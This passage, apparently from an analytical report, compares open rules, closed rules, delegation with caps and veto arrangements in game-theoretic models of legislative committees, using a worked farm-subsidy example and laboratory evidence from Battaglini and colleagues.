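At a bias of $200 million, for example, the band would start at a fall in farmers' other income of $100 million, although by assumption this income can only rise. At the lower end of the band, the committee is meant to propose raising subsidies by $300 million, and it would propose this for any finding between zero and $300 million. The chamber would expect farm income to end up $450 million too high if it passed the bill and $350 million too low if it didn't. It would therefore reject the bill, so the behavior described by the formulas is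 no longer an equilibrium.

The boundary of 0.157 between moderate and extreme committees still applies, since it falls just below 1/6. The upper threshold of 0.20 and the range of overspecialization above it no longer apply. The extreme group is therefore limited to committees between about $157 million and $167 million, which is why the worked example above used $160 million.

It is also fairly easy to find a different equilibrium in which a closed rule does well against a committee this biased. Suppose the chamber will pass a cut of exactly $200 million or any cut of $500 million or more, and will reject everything else. A committee with a bias of $200 million then behaves in the following way:

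- If it finds a rise below $550 million, it proposes the $200 million cut. The chamber infers that the rise is $275 million on average and passes the bill, because farm income will be $75 million too high on average, against $225 million too low under current law.
- If it finds a rise between $550 million and $700 million, it prefers current law to anything else that could pass, and leaves it in place.
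- If it finds a rise above $700 million, it proposes its preferred policy and the chamber passes it.

Under the closed rule, the chamber's expected loss is 0.0316, well below the 0.0833 without any study and about half the 0.0608 under the open rule. The model allows this result because the committee overstates nothing and the chamber always votes in its own interest. The original formulas give a closed-rule loss of 0.0827, hardly better than with no study.

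The same pair of limits also reverses the result in the example with a bias of $160 million and cheap study. The chamber's loss under the closed rule falls from 0.0474 to 0.0227, so it no longer prefers the open rule, under which its loss is 0.0464.

The original comparison was therefore lopsided. Gilligan and Krehbiel use the most informative equilibrium for the open rule, but for the closed rule they use one that works very well when the committee is moderate and poorly otherwise. Krishna and Morgan's *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) finds a more informative closed-rule equilibrium, in which the gains outweigh the chamber's distributional loss however far apart the two sides are. The case for closed rules is therefore stronger than Gilligan and Krehbiel claimed, at least within their model.

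## Does the argument survive other equilibria, rival experts and a laboratory test?

The more informative closed-rule equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan found applies to homogeneous committees, whose members all lean the same way. Some information still goes to waste, though less than under an open rule. Their results are much less favorable to closed rules when members lean in opposite directions.

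### Where the extra information comes from

A closed rule can do better than it does in the 1987 equilibrium, even with a moderate committee. The figures here come from applying the 1987 paper's assumptions to other equilibria, and Krishna and Morgan's own construction may differ in detail.

In the 1987 equilibrium for a committee with a bias of $50 million, the chamber rejects every bill that cuts subsidies by more than $300 million but less than $500 million. Suppose it makes one exception and accepts a cut of $400 million. A committee that wants a cut between $350 million and $450 million will now propose $400 million. The chamber infers from this bill that farmers' other income will rise by between $400 million and $500 million, or $450 million on average. The bill would leave farm income $50 million too high on average, and current law would leave it $50 million too low. The chamber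 is therefore indifferent between them, so passing the bill is consistent with its interests.

This one exception reduces the remaining uncertainty by three quarters, and the chamber's expected loss falls from 0.0032 to 0.0027. Two exceptions would be too many. If the chamber promised to pass cuts of $367 million and $433 million, the committees proposing $433 million would have found an average rise of $483 million. Current law would then be much closer to what the chamber wants, so the chamber would break its promise.

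At a bias of $50 million this is a small improvement. A committee with a bias of $300 million is a better test, because the chamber can learn nothing from it under an open rule and, in the 1987 paper, would never give it a closed rule. An equilibrium like the one for a bias of $200 million works here too. The chamber passes a cut of exactly $300 million, or any cut of $500 million or more, and rejects everything else. If the committee finds a rise below $700 million, it proposes the $300 million cut. If it finds a rise of between $700 million and $800 million, it leaves current law in place, and if it finds a larger rise, it gets its preferred policy. The chamber passes the $300 million cut because that cut would leave farm income $50 million too high on average, while current law would leave it $150 million too low.

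The chamber's expected loss is 0.0547, compared with 0.0833 under the open rule. Farm income ends up $120 million too high on average, which adds 0.0144 to the loss, but the reduction in uncertainty lowers it by 0.0431.

The effect on study is also large. Under an open rule this committee would not study, however small the cost, but under the closed rule it would accept a cost of up to 0.1007. The chamber also gains 0.0287 from the study, so the committee never studies when the cost exceeds their combined gain. The closed rule therefore still rewards study at levels of bias where Gilligan and Krehbiel thought the chamber should refuse to offer it.

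The argument so far assumes that the chamber and the committee reach a good equilibrium, but a closed rule has bad ones too. Babbling is possible, as it was under the open rule. If the chamber expects no information from bills, it keeps current law, and the committee has no reason to put information into a bill that will fail.

This bad equilibrium looks fragile, though. Suppose a committee with a bias of $50 million proposes cutting subsidies by $900 million. It would prefer this bill to current law only if it had found a rise of more than $750 million, and the chamber prefers the bill whenever the rise is more than $700 million. A chamber that considers why the committee would propose the bill should therefore pass it. The bill is credible because it moves policy in the direction the committee normally resists, and because under the closed rule the committee's own figure takes effect if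 the bill passes.

### Two members who lean in opposite directions

So far this report has treated the committee as one person. Gilligan and Krehbiel dropped this assumption in a 1989 paper on heterogeneous committees, whose members lean in opposite directions. Suppose a farm member wants total farm income to rise by $50 million and a budget member wants it to fall by $50 million. Both know exactly how much farmers' other income will rise, and each reports to the chamber without knowing what the other will say. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) sets out Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria for this case alongside Krishna and Morgan's and tests both in a laboratory.

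In Gilligan and Krehbiel's open-rule equilibrium, the chamber believes the two members if they agree. If they disagree, it ignores both reports and cuts subsidies by $500 million, as it would with no information. This keeps both members honest most of the time. Suppose other income will rise by $800 million. If both members say so, the chamber cuts $800 million and farm income doesn't change, which is $50 million away from what each member wants. If the farm member says $750 million instead, the chamber cuts $500 million and farm income rises by $300 million, far more than even the farm member wants.

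The threat fails when the truth is close to $500 million. If other income is going to rise by $550 million, the farm member would love the chamber to cut only $500 million, because farm income would then go up by exactly $50 million. Picking a quarrel with the budget member achieves this. The chamber therefore learns nothing beyond the fact that the rise is between $400 million and $600 million. In general this band is four times as wide as each member's bias, and the chamber's expected loss is:

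16x_c³/3

A second expert with the opposite bias removes most of the loss, because if either expert misreports, the other's report exposes the conflict. With a bias of $50 million, the loss is 0.0007, compared with 0.0159 for a single committee under the open rule.

Krishna and Morgan go further and find an open-rule equilibrium in which the chamber always learns the truth, by changing how the chamber responds to disagreement. Suppose the farm member reports a rise of $650 million and the budget member reports $700 million. One of them must be lying, and the chamber doesn't know which. If it splits the difference and cuts $675 million, whichever member lied gains.

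Suppose the chamber cuts $750 million instead. If the farm member lied and the true figure is $700 million, farm income falls by $50 million, which leaves the farm member $100 million from their target. Honesty would have left them $50 million away. If the budget member lied and the true figure is $650 million, farm income falls by $100 million, which is $50 million further than the budget member wanted. They would have been just as close to their target if they had been honest. Neither member gains by lying, so the chamber doesn't need to work out who lied. As long as neither member's bias is above $250 million, the chamber can find a suitable response to every pair of conflicting reports.

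### Why a closed rule can't match this

Under the closed rule, one member can propose a bill and the other member can only speak for or against it. Krishna and Morgan show that this rule always loses some information when the committee is divided.

The reason is that the proposer can always keep current law by proposing it. Suppose the farm member proposes the bill and other income will rise by $550 million. The chamber would like a cut of $550 million, but the farm member would rather keep the existing cut of $500 million and so proposes it. The same happens whenever the rise is slightly above $500 million, however small the farm member's bias. Under an open rule the chamber could respond by choosing a different cut.

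In Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed-rule equilibrium, the budget member acts as a check on the farm member. The farm member usually gets the policy they prefer, because the budget member would also rather have the bill than current law. When current law is closer to what the budget member wants, the farm member has to offer a compromise or accept defeat. The chamber's expected loss is:

x_c² − 8x_c³/3

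In these equilibria the closed rule always leaves less uncertainty than the open rule, but it tilts policy toward the proposer. At a bias of $50 million, the chamber's loss is 0.0022 under the closed rule and 0.0007 under the open rule, so the tilt hurts the chamber more than the extra information helps it. The two rules do equally well at $125 million, and at $200 million the loss is 0.0187 under the closed rule and 0.0427 under the open rule. Even on Gilligan and Krehbiel's own account, then, a divided committee should get a closed rule only if its members are fairly far apart.

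In Krishna and Morgan's closed-rule equilibrium, the chamber demands more of the proposer, and its loss is 4x_c³/3. That is lower than Gilligan and Krehbiel's loss at every bias, but higher than the zero loss in Krishna and Morgan's open-rule equilibrium.

Krishna and Morgan also find that a modified rule can give the chamber everything it wants. In the version Gilligan and Krehbiel studied, both members propose bills and the chamber chooses one of the two bills or current law. The farm member can no longer force the chamber back to current law, because the budget member's bill is still available.

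In the farm example, a code for the two bills could make this work, at least away from the ends of the range. Suppose other income will rise by $700 million. The farm member proposes a cut of $700 million and the budget member proposes one of $600 million, and the chamber knows that a $100 million gap means the farm member's bill is right. If the farm member instead proposes a cut of $650 million, the gap is only $50 million, and the chamber punishes the farm member by passing the $600 million cut. Farm income then rises by $100 million, which is no closer to the farm member's target than the honest result. The budget member can't gain either, because any bill they could propose that would replace the farm member's would cut subsidies by less than $700 million.

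This code requires a member who wants deeper cuts to propose a shallow one and have no reason to do anything else. The budget member would do equally well with a cut of $500 million, which would ruin the code. Such equilibria are possible, but it's hard to see how two members of Congress would end up in one.

### Krehbiel's reply

In a 2001 reply to Krishna and Morgan, Krehbiel accepted that their results for homogeneous committees changed little about what we should expect to see in a legislature. He objected to the heterogeneous case, where he found the signaling in their main result distinctly less plausible than in the earlier models. He also cited studies of the House that found more heterogeneous committees tend to get more restrictive rules.

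The signaling in the example above might seem implausible. The chamber hears reports of $650 million and $700 million and cuts subsidies by $750 million, which is sensible only if it now believes that the true figure is $750 million. But the budget member wants a large cut, so they have reason to overstate the rise and none to understate it. A chamber that knew this would be much more likely to conclude that the truth lay between the two reports, and acting on that conclusion would reward the liar. Game theory allows the strange belief because the two members never disagree in equilibrium, so the chamber has no experience that could correct it.

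Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium doesn't look much more natural than Krishna and Morgan's. When their chamber hears $650 million and $700 million, it treats the reports as uninformative and cuts $500 million. Both constructions also depend on the members having identical information. Suppose the members make honest estimates of $700 million and $701 million. To deter lying, Krishna and Morgan's chamber has to respond with a cut of at least $800 million or at most $601 million. Gilligan and Krehbiel's chamber cuts $500 million. An honest difference of $1 million would therefore move policy by about $100 million in one equilibrium and $200 million in the other. On plausibility alone, Krehbiel's objection counts at least as much against his own model.

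The House evidence gives the argument more support, because bills from divided committees tend to get restrictive rules. If an open rule already gave the chamber everything a divided committee knew, as Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium implies, there would be little reason to restrict amendments to that committee's bills. However, "restrictive" can include modified rules, which Krishna and Morgan find can do just as well as open ones. Party leaders could also produce the correlation by restricting amendments on the bills that divide a committee. Battaglini and colleagues describe the field evidence on informational theory as conflicting, partly because nobody outside a committee can observe what its members knew.

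### Would the second expert bother to study?

The comparison for divided committees assumes that both members already know the facts. Rival experts look less attractive if learning the facts takes effort. We can reuse the 1987 assumptions, with each member's bias at $50 million, an open rule, and a chamber that can see who has studied.

If only one member studies, the chamber's loss is 0.0159. If the other also studies and the chamber then learns the truth, its loss falls to zero. Each member's own loss falls by the same amount, so the second member will study only if the effort is equivalent to a loss of at most 0.0159, although the first would have accepted up to 0.0674. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.03, only one member will study, and the chamber will again have a single biased expert. A closed rule for that expert would reduce the chamber's loss to about 0.003.

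The second member also ignores the benefit to the other two players. The second member's study is worth 0.0159 to each of the three, or 0.0477 in total, so at a cost of 0.03 the member won't study even though the group would gain. This is the underspecialization problem from the one-sided case, and it is worse here because the first expert has already provided most of the value. Opposed experts are a good substitute for a closed rule only when the cost of study is low.

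### The laboratory test

Battaglini and colleagues ran their experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with 320 undergraduates in the main sessions and 233 in additional ones. In most sessions, students worked in groups of two advisers and one decision-maker. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100. The decision-maker wanted the action to equal this number. One adviser wanted it to be 10 or 20 higher, depending on the session, and the other wanted it to be lower by the same amount. Biases of 10 and 20 correspond to $100 million and $200 million in the farm example.

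Under the open rule, the decision-maker read a message from each adviser and could choose any action. Under the closed rule, the decision-maker had to choose between the first adviser's proposal and a status quo of 50, and the second adviser could only send a message. Other sessions had one adviser and an open rule. Students kept the same role but changed partners at random after each round, so they couldn't build a reputation with any one partner. Each student earned about US$16, including a fee for turning up, with payments based on three randomly chosen rounds.

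Both advisers saw the number on their screens for free, so the experiment can test how informatively they report what they know, but not whether a closed rule makes them study. Battaglini and colleagues also didn't run any sessions with one adviser under a closed rule, which is the case the 1987 argument is about.

Under the open rule, the advisers exaggerated heavily. The true number lay between their two messages in more than 95% of rounds. The messages were 48 points apart on average at the lower bias and 75 at the higher one, although the actions the advisers wanted were only 20 and 40 points apart. Decision-makers tended to choose an action near the average of the two messages. This works quite well if both advisers exaggerate by similar amounts, but it fails if one says 0 and the other says 100, because the average is then 50 whatever the truth is. At the higher bias, advisers sent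 these extreme messages for a wide range of true numbers. When the true number rose by 10, the decision-maker's action rose by about 8.5 at the lower bias and 6 at the higher one.

The advisers did not follow the strategies in either theory, but the results looked more like Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium. Decision-makers chose 50 much more often than the true number was near 50, especially when the bias was high, and the advice was less informative when the bias was higher. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, more bias makes no difference under the open rule. Their equilibrium also requires the decision-maker to respond to conflicting messages in a way that makes lying unprofitable. The students' responses met this condition for only about half of the possible numbers, mostly those closer to 50. This gives some support to Krehbiel's doubts about the plausibility of their equilibrium,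 at least for students who had an hour and a half to get used to the game.

Under the closed rule, the first adviser proposed almost exactly what they wanted in 70% of rounds at the lower bias and 53% at the higher one. They proposed what the decision-maker wanted in about 3% of rounds. Decision-makers accepted nearly all proposals below the status quo of 50. The first adviser always wanted a higher action than the decision-maker did, so these proposals went against the adviser's interests, like a farm committee's proposal to cut subsidies by $900 million. Proposals slightly above 50 were suspicious, and decision-makers rejected more than half of them.

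The table compares the decision-maker's expected loss in theory with the average loss in the experiment, on the same scale as the farm example. With no information, the loss would be 0.0833.

| Bias | Procedure | Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction | Krishna and Morgan's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One adviser, open rule | 0.0308 | 0.0308 | 0.0134 |
| 0.1 | Two advisers, open rule | 0.0053 | 0 | 0.0094 |
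| 0.1 | Two advisers, closed rule | 0.0073 | 0.0013 | 0.0131 |
| 0.2 | One adviser, open rule | 0.0608 | 0.0608 | 0.0383 |
| 0.2 | Two advisers, open rule | 0.0427 | 0 | 0.0307 |
| 0.2 | Two advisers, closed rule | 0.0187 | 0.0107 | 0.0368 |

Biased advisers were useful under every procedure. Even in the worst case, the decision-maker lost less than half as much as they would have with no information. The closed rule tilted the outcome toward the first adviser, as Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted. The tilt averaged about 6 or 7 points, compared with at most 2 or 3 under the open rule.

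Battaglini and colleagues' experiment did not support the prediction that matters most to the case for closed rules. At the higher bias, 0.2, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibria imply that a closed rule should cut the decision-maker's loss by more than half. In the experiment, both the loss and the uncertainty left in the outcome were slightly higher under the closed rule than under the open one. Battaglini and colleagues say that their comparison of the two rules weakly favors Gilligan and Krehbiel, because the open rule's advantage was statistically significant only at the lower bias, where the theory predicts that the open rule should be better. This seems generous, given that the closed rule showed no advantage at the higher bias, where the theory predicts a large one.

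Still, the tests had little statistical power. The main comparisons between rules use four averages for each procedure and bias, so only a very consistent difference could be significant. The open rule's advantage at the lower bias had a p-value of 0.057 even on a one-sided test. The tests could have missed a moderate benefit from a closed rule at the higher bias, though they would probably have detected one as large as the theory predicts.

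At a bias of 0.1, the loss with a single adviser under the open rule was 0.0134, less than half the predicted 0.0308 and slightly below the 0.0153 that the 1987 formulas give for a closed rule. Other cheap-talk experiments have also found such overcommunication, in which advisers reveal more than self-interest alone would lead them to and listeners use the information. If committees behave like this, an open rule loses less information than the model predicts, and a closed rule has less to add. However, advisers might also reveal more than predicted under a closed rule, and without closed-rule sessions one can't tell which effect is larger.

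Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias helped less than either theory predicts, and the improvement over a single adviser was not statistically significant. Battaglini and colleagues attribute this to what they call the confusion effect, in which decision-makers tend to follow a single message but tend to ignore two conflicting ones and choose 50. The students did choose 50 more often with two advisers, though the difference was significant only at the higher bias. But averaging messages of 0 and 100 also gives 50, so some of the apparent confusion may be a reasonable response to two advisers who both exaggerated as much as they could.

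Most of these results held up in the additional sessions. Some of these sessions kept the same three students together for all 30 rounds, which might have helped them reach a better equilibrium. With fixed partners and the lower bias, the loss under the open rule fell to 0.0046, about half its level in the main sessions, but the loss under the closed rule fell less, to 0.0101.

The closed rule did best when the second adviser could report a range such as "between 40 and 55", as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 model, instead of a single number. With range reports and the lower bias, the closed rule left about half as much uncertainty as the open rule (0.0047 against 0.0093), a significant difference. The decision-maker's total loss, which includes the tilt, was also lower under the closed rule (0.0075 against 0.0094), but that difference was not significant. At the higher bias, where the closed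 rule should have had its largest advantage, total loss was higher under the closed rule (0.0351) than under the open rule (0.0307).

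## Is there a better way than a closed rule to obtain expertise?

Battaglini and colleagues compared only open and closed rules, but a real chamber can also let the committee decide, let it decide within limits, pay for the research, or appoint different members. The farm committee with a bias of $50 million is a convenient test for most of these options.

### Handing over the decision

If the chamber delegates fully, it also gives up its veto, and an informed committee always raises total farm income by $50 million. The chamber's loss is then x_c², or 0.0025, compared with 0.0032 under a closed rule, so it does slightly worse by keeping its veto. The veto protects the chamber when current law is nearly right, but it also makes the committee's bills harder to interpret, which hurts the chamber more than the protection helps.

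*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) reaches the same ranking in a general model. A principal (whoever holds the right to decide) does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to decide after hearing the agent's advice, unless their disagreement is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the agent's choice also usually hurts the principal, unless the disagreement is extreme. In the farm example, the chamber does better with full delegation to an informed committee than with an uninformed decision until the committee's bias reaches about $289 million. Under an open rule, the committee's advice stops conveying any information once the bias reaches $250 million, and below that point the chamber's loss is always more than x_c², its loss under full delegation.

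The chamber can do better still by delegating with a limit. The committee always wants higher subsidies than the chamber does, so the limit belongs on the generous side. Suppose the committee may choose any policy that cuts subsidies by at least $50 million. The limit affects it only if it finds a rise in other income of less than $100 million. In those cases farm income ends up between $50 million too low and $50 million too high, and on average it is exactly what the chamber wants. The chamber's expected loss is:

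x_c² − (4/3)x_c³

With a bias of $50 million this is 0.0023. If losses are squared and all values of w are equally likely, no other list of permitted policies does better. The literature on such limits goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s.

| Committee's bias | Open rule | Closed rule | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.0159 | 0.0032 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
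| $100 million | 0.0308 | 0.0153 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| $200 million | 0.0608 | 0.0316 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| $300 million | 0.0833 | 0.0547 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The table gives the chamber's expected loss after the committee has studied. For the two larger biases, the closed-rule column uses the more informative equilibria, in which the chamber passes one generous bill, or any cut at least as deep as current law's. Here the veto beats full delegation, which fits Dessein's exception for extreme disagreement.

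However, the veto's advantage at these biases depends on the chamber rejecting bills that it should want. With a bias of $200 million, the one generous bill that passes is a cut of $200 million. Suppose the committee instead proposes to leave subsidies unchanged. It would prefer this to the $200 million cut only if it had found a rise of less than $300 million, so the chamber should expect a rise of about $150 million. On average, passing the bill would leave farm income $150 million too high, while keeping current law would leave it $350 million too low. A chamber that worked this out would pass the bill, and the committee would stop settling for the $200 million cut. A cap avoids this problem if the chamber can commit to it in advance.

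A veto can have the same effect as a cap if the status quo is chosen correctly. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, proves that a principal with a veto can get any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives, provided the principal chooses what happens after a veto. In the farm example, the right status quo would be a cut of $50 million. The committee would keep that status quo if it found a rise below $100 million and would otherwise get its preferred policy, so the chamber's loss would again be 0.0023.

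But a legislature can rarely choose its current law. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, point out that the chamber would first have to change it by passing a separate bill written by a different, unbiased committee. They suggest that the House might use the discharge petition instead. If 218 members sign one, they can take a measure away from its committee, and the House could threaten to do this whenever a committee's bill exceeded the cap.

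Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) disputes Dessein's ranking. In his model, the veto beats delegation at every feasible level of disagreement if the prospect of rejection makes the agent drop low-quality proposals. The farm example can't show this benefit because a bill there is only a number and has no quality.

### Which procedure rewards study the most?

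Full delegation is slightly better for the chamber once the committee knows the facts, but slightly worse at getting the committee to learn them. The rounded figures below assume a bias of $50 million and exclude the cost of study.

| Procedure | Committee's loss without study | Committee's loss after study | Most it will pay to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 0.0858 | 0.0184 | 0.0674 |
| Full delegation with a cap | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0830 |
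| Full delegation | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| Closed rule | 0.0858 | 0.0007 | 0.0852 |

How much a committee gains from studying depends on what it would get without studying. Under full delegation, a committee that hasn't studied cuts subsidies by $450 million, and farm income rises on average by the $50 million the committee wants, so it gets the tilt in policy without doing any work. Under a closed rule with a sensible status quo, the chamber keeps its $500 million cut unless the committee has studied.

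This matters to the chamber only when the cost of study is between 0.0833 and 0.0852. In that range, the committee studies under a closed rule, and the chamber's loss is 0.0032. Under full delegation, the committee wouldn't study but would still shift the policy toward its own preference, and the chamber's loss would be 0.0858. The range is wider for more biased committees. With a bias of $150 million, it runs from 0.0833 to 0.0878.

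In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the chamber can see whether the committee has studied, so it could combine the two procedures. It could promise to adopt the committee's policy if the committee has studied and to cut subsidies by $500 million if it hasn't. The committee would then study even if the effort lowered its payoff by up to 0.0858, and the chamber's loss would be 0.0025. Both figures are better than under the closed rule. A closed rule has roughly the same effect as this promise when current law is what an uninformed chamber would choose. But the combined promise requires more commitment from the chamber, and it would fail if the committee could convincingly pretend to study.

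### Taking away the safe choice

Another way to encourage study is to make being uninformed worse for the agent. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) assumes that the agent and the principal want the same thing once the facts are known. The principal can't see how hard the agent worked and, in the basic version, can't motivate the agent with money, but it can commit in advance to a list of permitted choices.

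In Szalay's example there are three states of the world, each with its own best action. The best action gives each side 0, an action one step off gives −4, and an action two steps off gives −16. The two extreme states each have probability 3/8, and the middle state has probability 1/4. An agent who doesn't know the state takes the middle action, for an expected payoff of −3. Learning the state is therefore worth 3 to the agent and 6 to both sides together, and the agent won't study if studying costs more than 3.

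If the principal now bans the middle action, an ignorant agent has to gamble on an extreme, with an expected payoff of −7. An informed agent chooses correctly in the extreme states and is one step off in the middle state, for an expected payoff of −1. Learning the state is therefore worth 6 to the agent, who will study if the effort, in payoff units, is less than that. Because the ban lowers the payoff in the middle state, it benefits the two sides jointly only if the effort is between 3 and 4.

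When the choices form a continuous range, Szalay finds that the best list leaves out at most one stretch, centered on what an ignorant agent would choose. In one numerical case with all states equally likely, the stretch is about 4.5% of the range. It shrinks to nothing for agents who care very little about the decision, because they hardly respond to the missing options, and for agents who care a great deal, because they would study anyway. Szalay's example is a judge who must either convict or acquit, and so has to read the evidence closely.

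A cap removes extreme choices because the two sides disagree, while Szalay's ban removes moderate ones to encourage effort. A closed rule also has a gap in the middle, since in the 1987 equilibrium the chamber rejects cuts between $300 million and $500 million. But the gap is in the wrong place to encourage study, because an ignorant committee would like a cut of $450 million and loses little by settling for $500 million. If the chamber instead delegated the decision but forbade cuts between $350 million and $550 million, the gap would be equally wide and the chamber's loss after study would be the same 0.0032. An ignorant committee, however, would miss its target by $100 million on average, so study would be worth 0.0927 to it instead of 0.0852.

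The chamber would have to stick to the ban even when the committee had good evidence for a cut of $450 million. Szalay limits the model to settings where nobody can reconsider the list once the agent has the facts, as in a trial, so it is a poor fit for a legislature that can pass another bill next week.

### When plain advice produces more study

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model the committee learns everything or nothing, which makes the open rule look worse than it may be. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani 2016), an expert gathers information a little at a time by running trials at a fixed cost each. Each trial succeeds with a probability equal to the unknown quantity. A committee might do this by asking randomly chosen farmers a yes-or-no question. The expert then advises by cheap talk, as under an open rule.

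Rough knowledge is easier to report honestly than exact knowledge. After a single trial, the committee has only two possible findings, and a lie would move the subsidy by $333 million. In general, an expert who has run n trials can honestly report the full result if its bias is no more than 1/(2(n + 2)). An expert with a bias of $50 million can honestly report the results of up to eight trials.

Suppose that a trial costs 1/35, or about 0.0286, and that the chamber can't see whether the committee has run one. One trial reduces the expected loss from 1/12 to 1/18, a gain of about 0.0278. This is less than the cost, so neither the chamber nor a committee with full authority would run the trial. But Argenziano and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which a committee that can only advise runs it.

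In this equilibrium, the chamber expects the committee to run a trial. It cuts subsidies by $333 million if the committee reports a low result and by $667 million if it reports a high one. A committee that skipped the trial would still have to report one or the other. It would report a low result, and farm income would end up $167 million higher on average, far more than the $50 million it wants. An uninformed committee would prefer a moderate cut, but no message leads to one, so the committee is better off running the trial. The lack of such a message has the same effect as the missing option in Szalay, but nobody has to ban anything.

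In this case, the committee runs the trial under an open rule, and the chamber's loss is 0.0556. The committee would also run the trial under a closed rule, but the chamber's loss would be 0.0581. Under full delegation, the committee runs no trial and the loss is 0.0858. The chamber already uses everything the committee knows under an open rule here, so a closed rule would only shift the outcome toward the committee's preference.

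If the chamber can see how many trials the committee has run, it can also threaten to ignore a committee that has done too few. Argenziano and colleagues compare this to American courts, where a judge can exclude an expert witness whose testimony lacks sufficient facts. They give conditions under which advice beats both full delegation and the decision-maker's own research in every equilibrium, leaving out those where another equilibrium would be better for one side and no worse for the other. For a bias of $50 million, the conditions hold if each trial costs at least 0.0019 when the chamber can see the trials, or 0.0083 when it can't. If trials cost less, the expert would know more than it could honestly report, and the result isn't guaranteed. The extra effort also depends on which equilibrium the two sides reach. In the expert's favorite equilibrium, the expert does only as much research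 as the decision-maker would have done alone.

Advice can also be better than delegation when the expert chooses what to study. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay 2019) models an expert and a decision-maker whose ideal policies are only partly aligned, and the expert chooses how much to learn about each policy. A farm committee, for example, might study what farmers will earn, which both sides need to know, or which subsidies its own districts would like best. With full authority, the expert learns its own ideal policy and adopts it. If it can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such self-interested research, which hurts the expert too. Deimen and Szalay identify the problems in which the expert responds by gathering information equally useful to both sides, and in these problems advice is better than delegation. A closed rule seems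 closer to delegation, since the committee's bill usually becomes law as written.

According to *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), the discount hurts the expert most when extreme outcomes are fairly likely. This could strengthen the case for advice, because it gives the expert more reason to do research that the decision-maker will believe. But Deimen and Szalay (2024) find that a greater risk of extreme outcomes lowers the payoff from advice relative to unrestricted delegation, while an increase in variance alone doesn't change which of the two is better. Whether a greater risk of extreme outcomes favors advice probably depends on whether the expert can choose what to learn.

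### Paying for staff and choosing the members

Besides changing the procedure, the chamber could make study worthwhile by paying for staff. If hearings cost the committee 0.1, none of the procedures in the second table would induce it to hold them, but the chamber could cover the shortfall. With a bias of $50 million, it would have to contribute 0.0326 under an open rule, 0.0167 under full delegation and 0.0148 under a closed rule. Adding the contribution to the chamber's expected loss gives totals of 0.0485, 0.0192 and 0.0180, all well below the 0.0833 it loses with no study.

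Funding for staff can therefore fix the underspecialization that remains under a closed rule, and a closed rule reduces the funding needed. But funding doesn't make the committee more candid, and an open rule still leaves a loss of 0.0159 because of the committee's bias.

The chamber could reduce the committee's bias by choosing different members, an option Gilligan and Krehbiel studied in a 1990 paper. In their 1987 formulas, a committee with a bias of $10 million leaves the chamber with a loss of 0.0033 under an open rule, almost the same as a committee with a bias of $50 million under a closed rule. A committee with no bias would tell the chamber everything under an open rule, and would pay up to 0.0833 to study.

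On these figures, a chamber that could appoint unbiased members without any drawback would not need closed rules. But the members who care most about farm income may also find it easiest to study. Suppose the effort of studying lowers a farm-state member's payoff by 0.05 and an unbiased member's by 0.09. The unbiased members won't study, so the chamber's loss is 0.0833 if it appoints them and 0.0032 if it appoints farm-state members and uses a closed rule.

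### A committee that has to ask a lobbyist

Ambrus and colleagues give a different reason for appointing a biased committee. In their model, only a biased lobbyist knows the facts, and the committee can't learn them through its own work. The chamber first chooses the committee's bias and the rule. The lobbyist then sends the committee a cheap-talk message, and the committee proposes a bill. Current law in the model is so bad that the chamber never rejects a bill under a closed rule, which makes the closed rule equivalent to full delegation to the committee.

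The lobbyist reveals more to a committee that shares its aims and has the power to act on them. The chamber can therefore get more information by tilting the committee toward the lobbyist, but the policy then tilts too. In the farm example, the best arrangement depends on the lobbyist's bias:

- Up to about $167 million, the chamber should use a closed rule and a committee with exactly the same preferences as the lobbyist.
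- From there to about $322 million, it should keep the closed rule but choose a committee whose bias lies between its own preferences and the lobbyist's. If the lobbyist's bias is $200 million, the best committee has a bias of about $145 million. The chamber's loss is 0.0384, compared with 0.0608 if it talked to the lobbyist directly.
- Between $322 million and $500 million, it should use an open rule and a committee that leans against the lobbyist.
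- Above $500 million, no committee can get anything useful out of the lobbyist.

A hostile committee helps because the lobbyist then loses less by making a modest request. When the farm lobbyist asks for a lot, the committee sometimes tells the chamber that farmers need only a little. The chamber knows this, so when it hears "a little" it gives somewhat more than it otherwise would, including when the lobbyist truthfully says so. The benefit is small. With a lobbyist's bias of $400 million, the chamber's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0800. The committee also has to misreport with just the right frequency, although Ambrus and colleagues argue that a little uncertainty about its preferences would have the same effect.

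### An expert who wants the same thing whatever the facts

The farm committee is biased, but its bills can be informative under a closed rule because what it wants still depends on the facts. Other experts may want the same decision whatever the facts are. A prosecutor may want a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a financial adviser may recommend whichever product pays the highest commission.

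*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* illustrates the problem using an example with a policy maker and a political adviser. The policy maker can keep the status quo or adopt a mild or an aggressive new policy. Each new policy is right in one of two equally likely states, and only the adviser knows which state holds. The policy maker gets 1 from the right new policy, −3 from the wrong one and 0 from the status quo. In either state, the adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo.

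The policy maker learns nothing from the adviser by following a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting proposals. The adviser always proposes the aggressive policy if the policy maker will accept it, and always proposes the mild policy if the policy maker will accept only that. Either way the new policy is wrong half the time, for an average payoff of −1, so the policy maker does better to keep the status quo, which has a payoff of 0.

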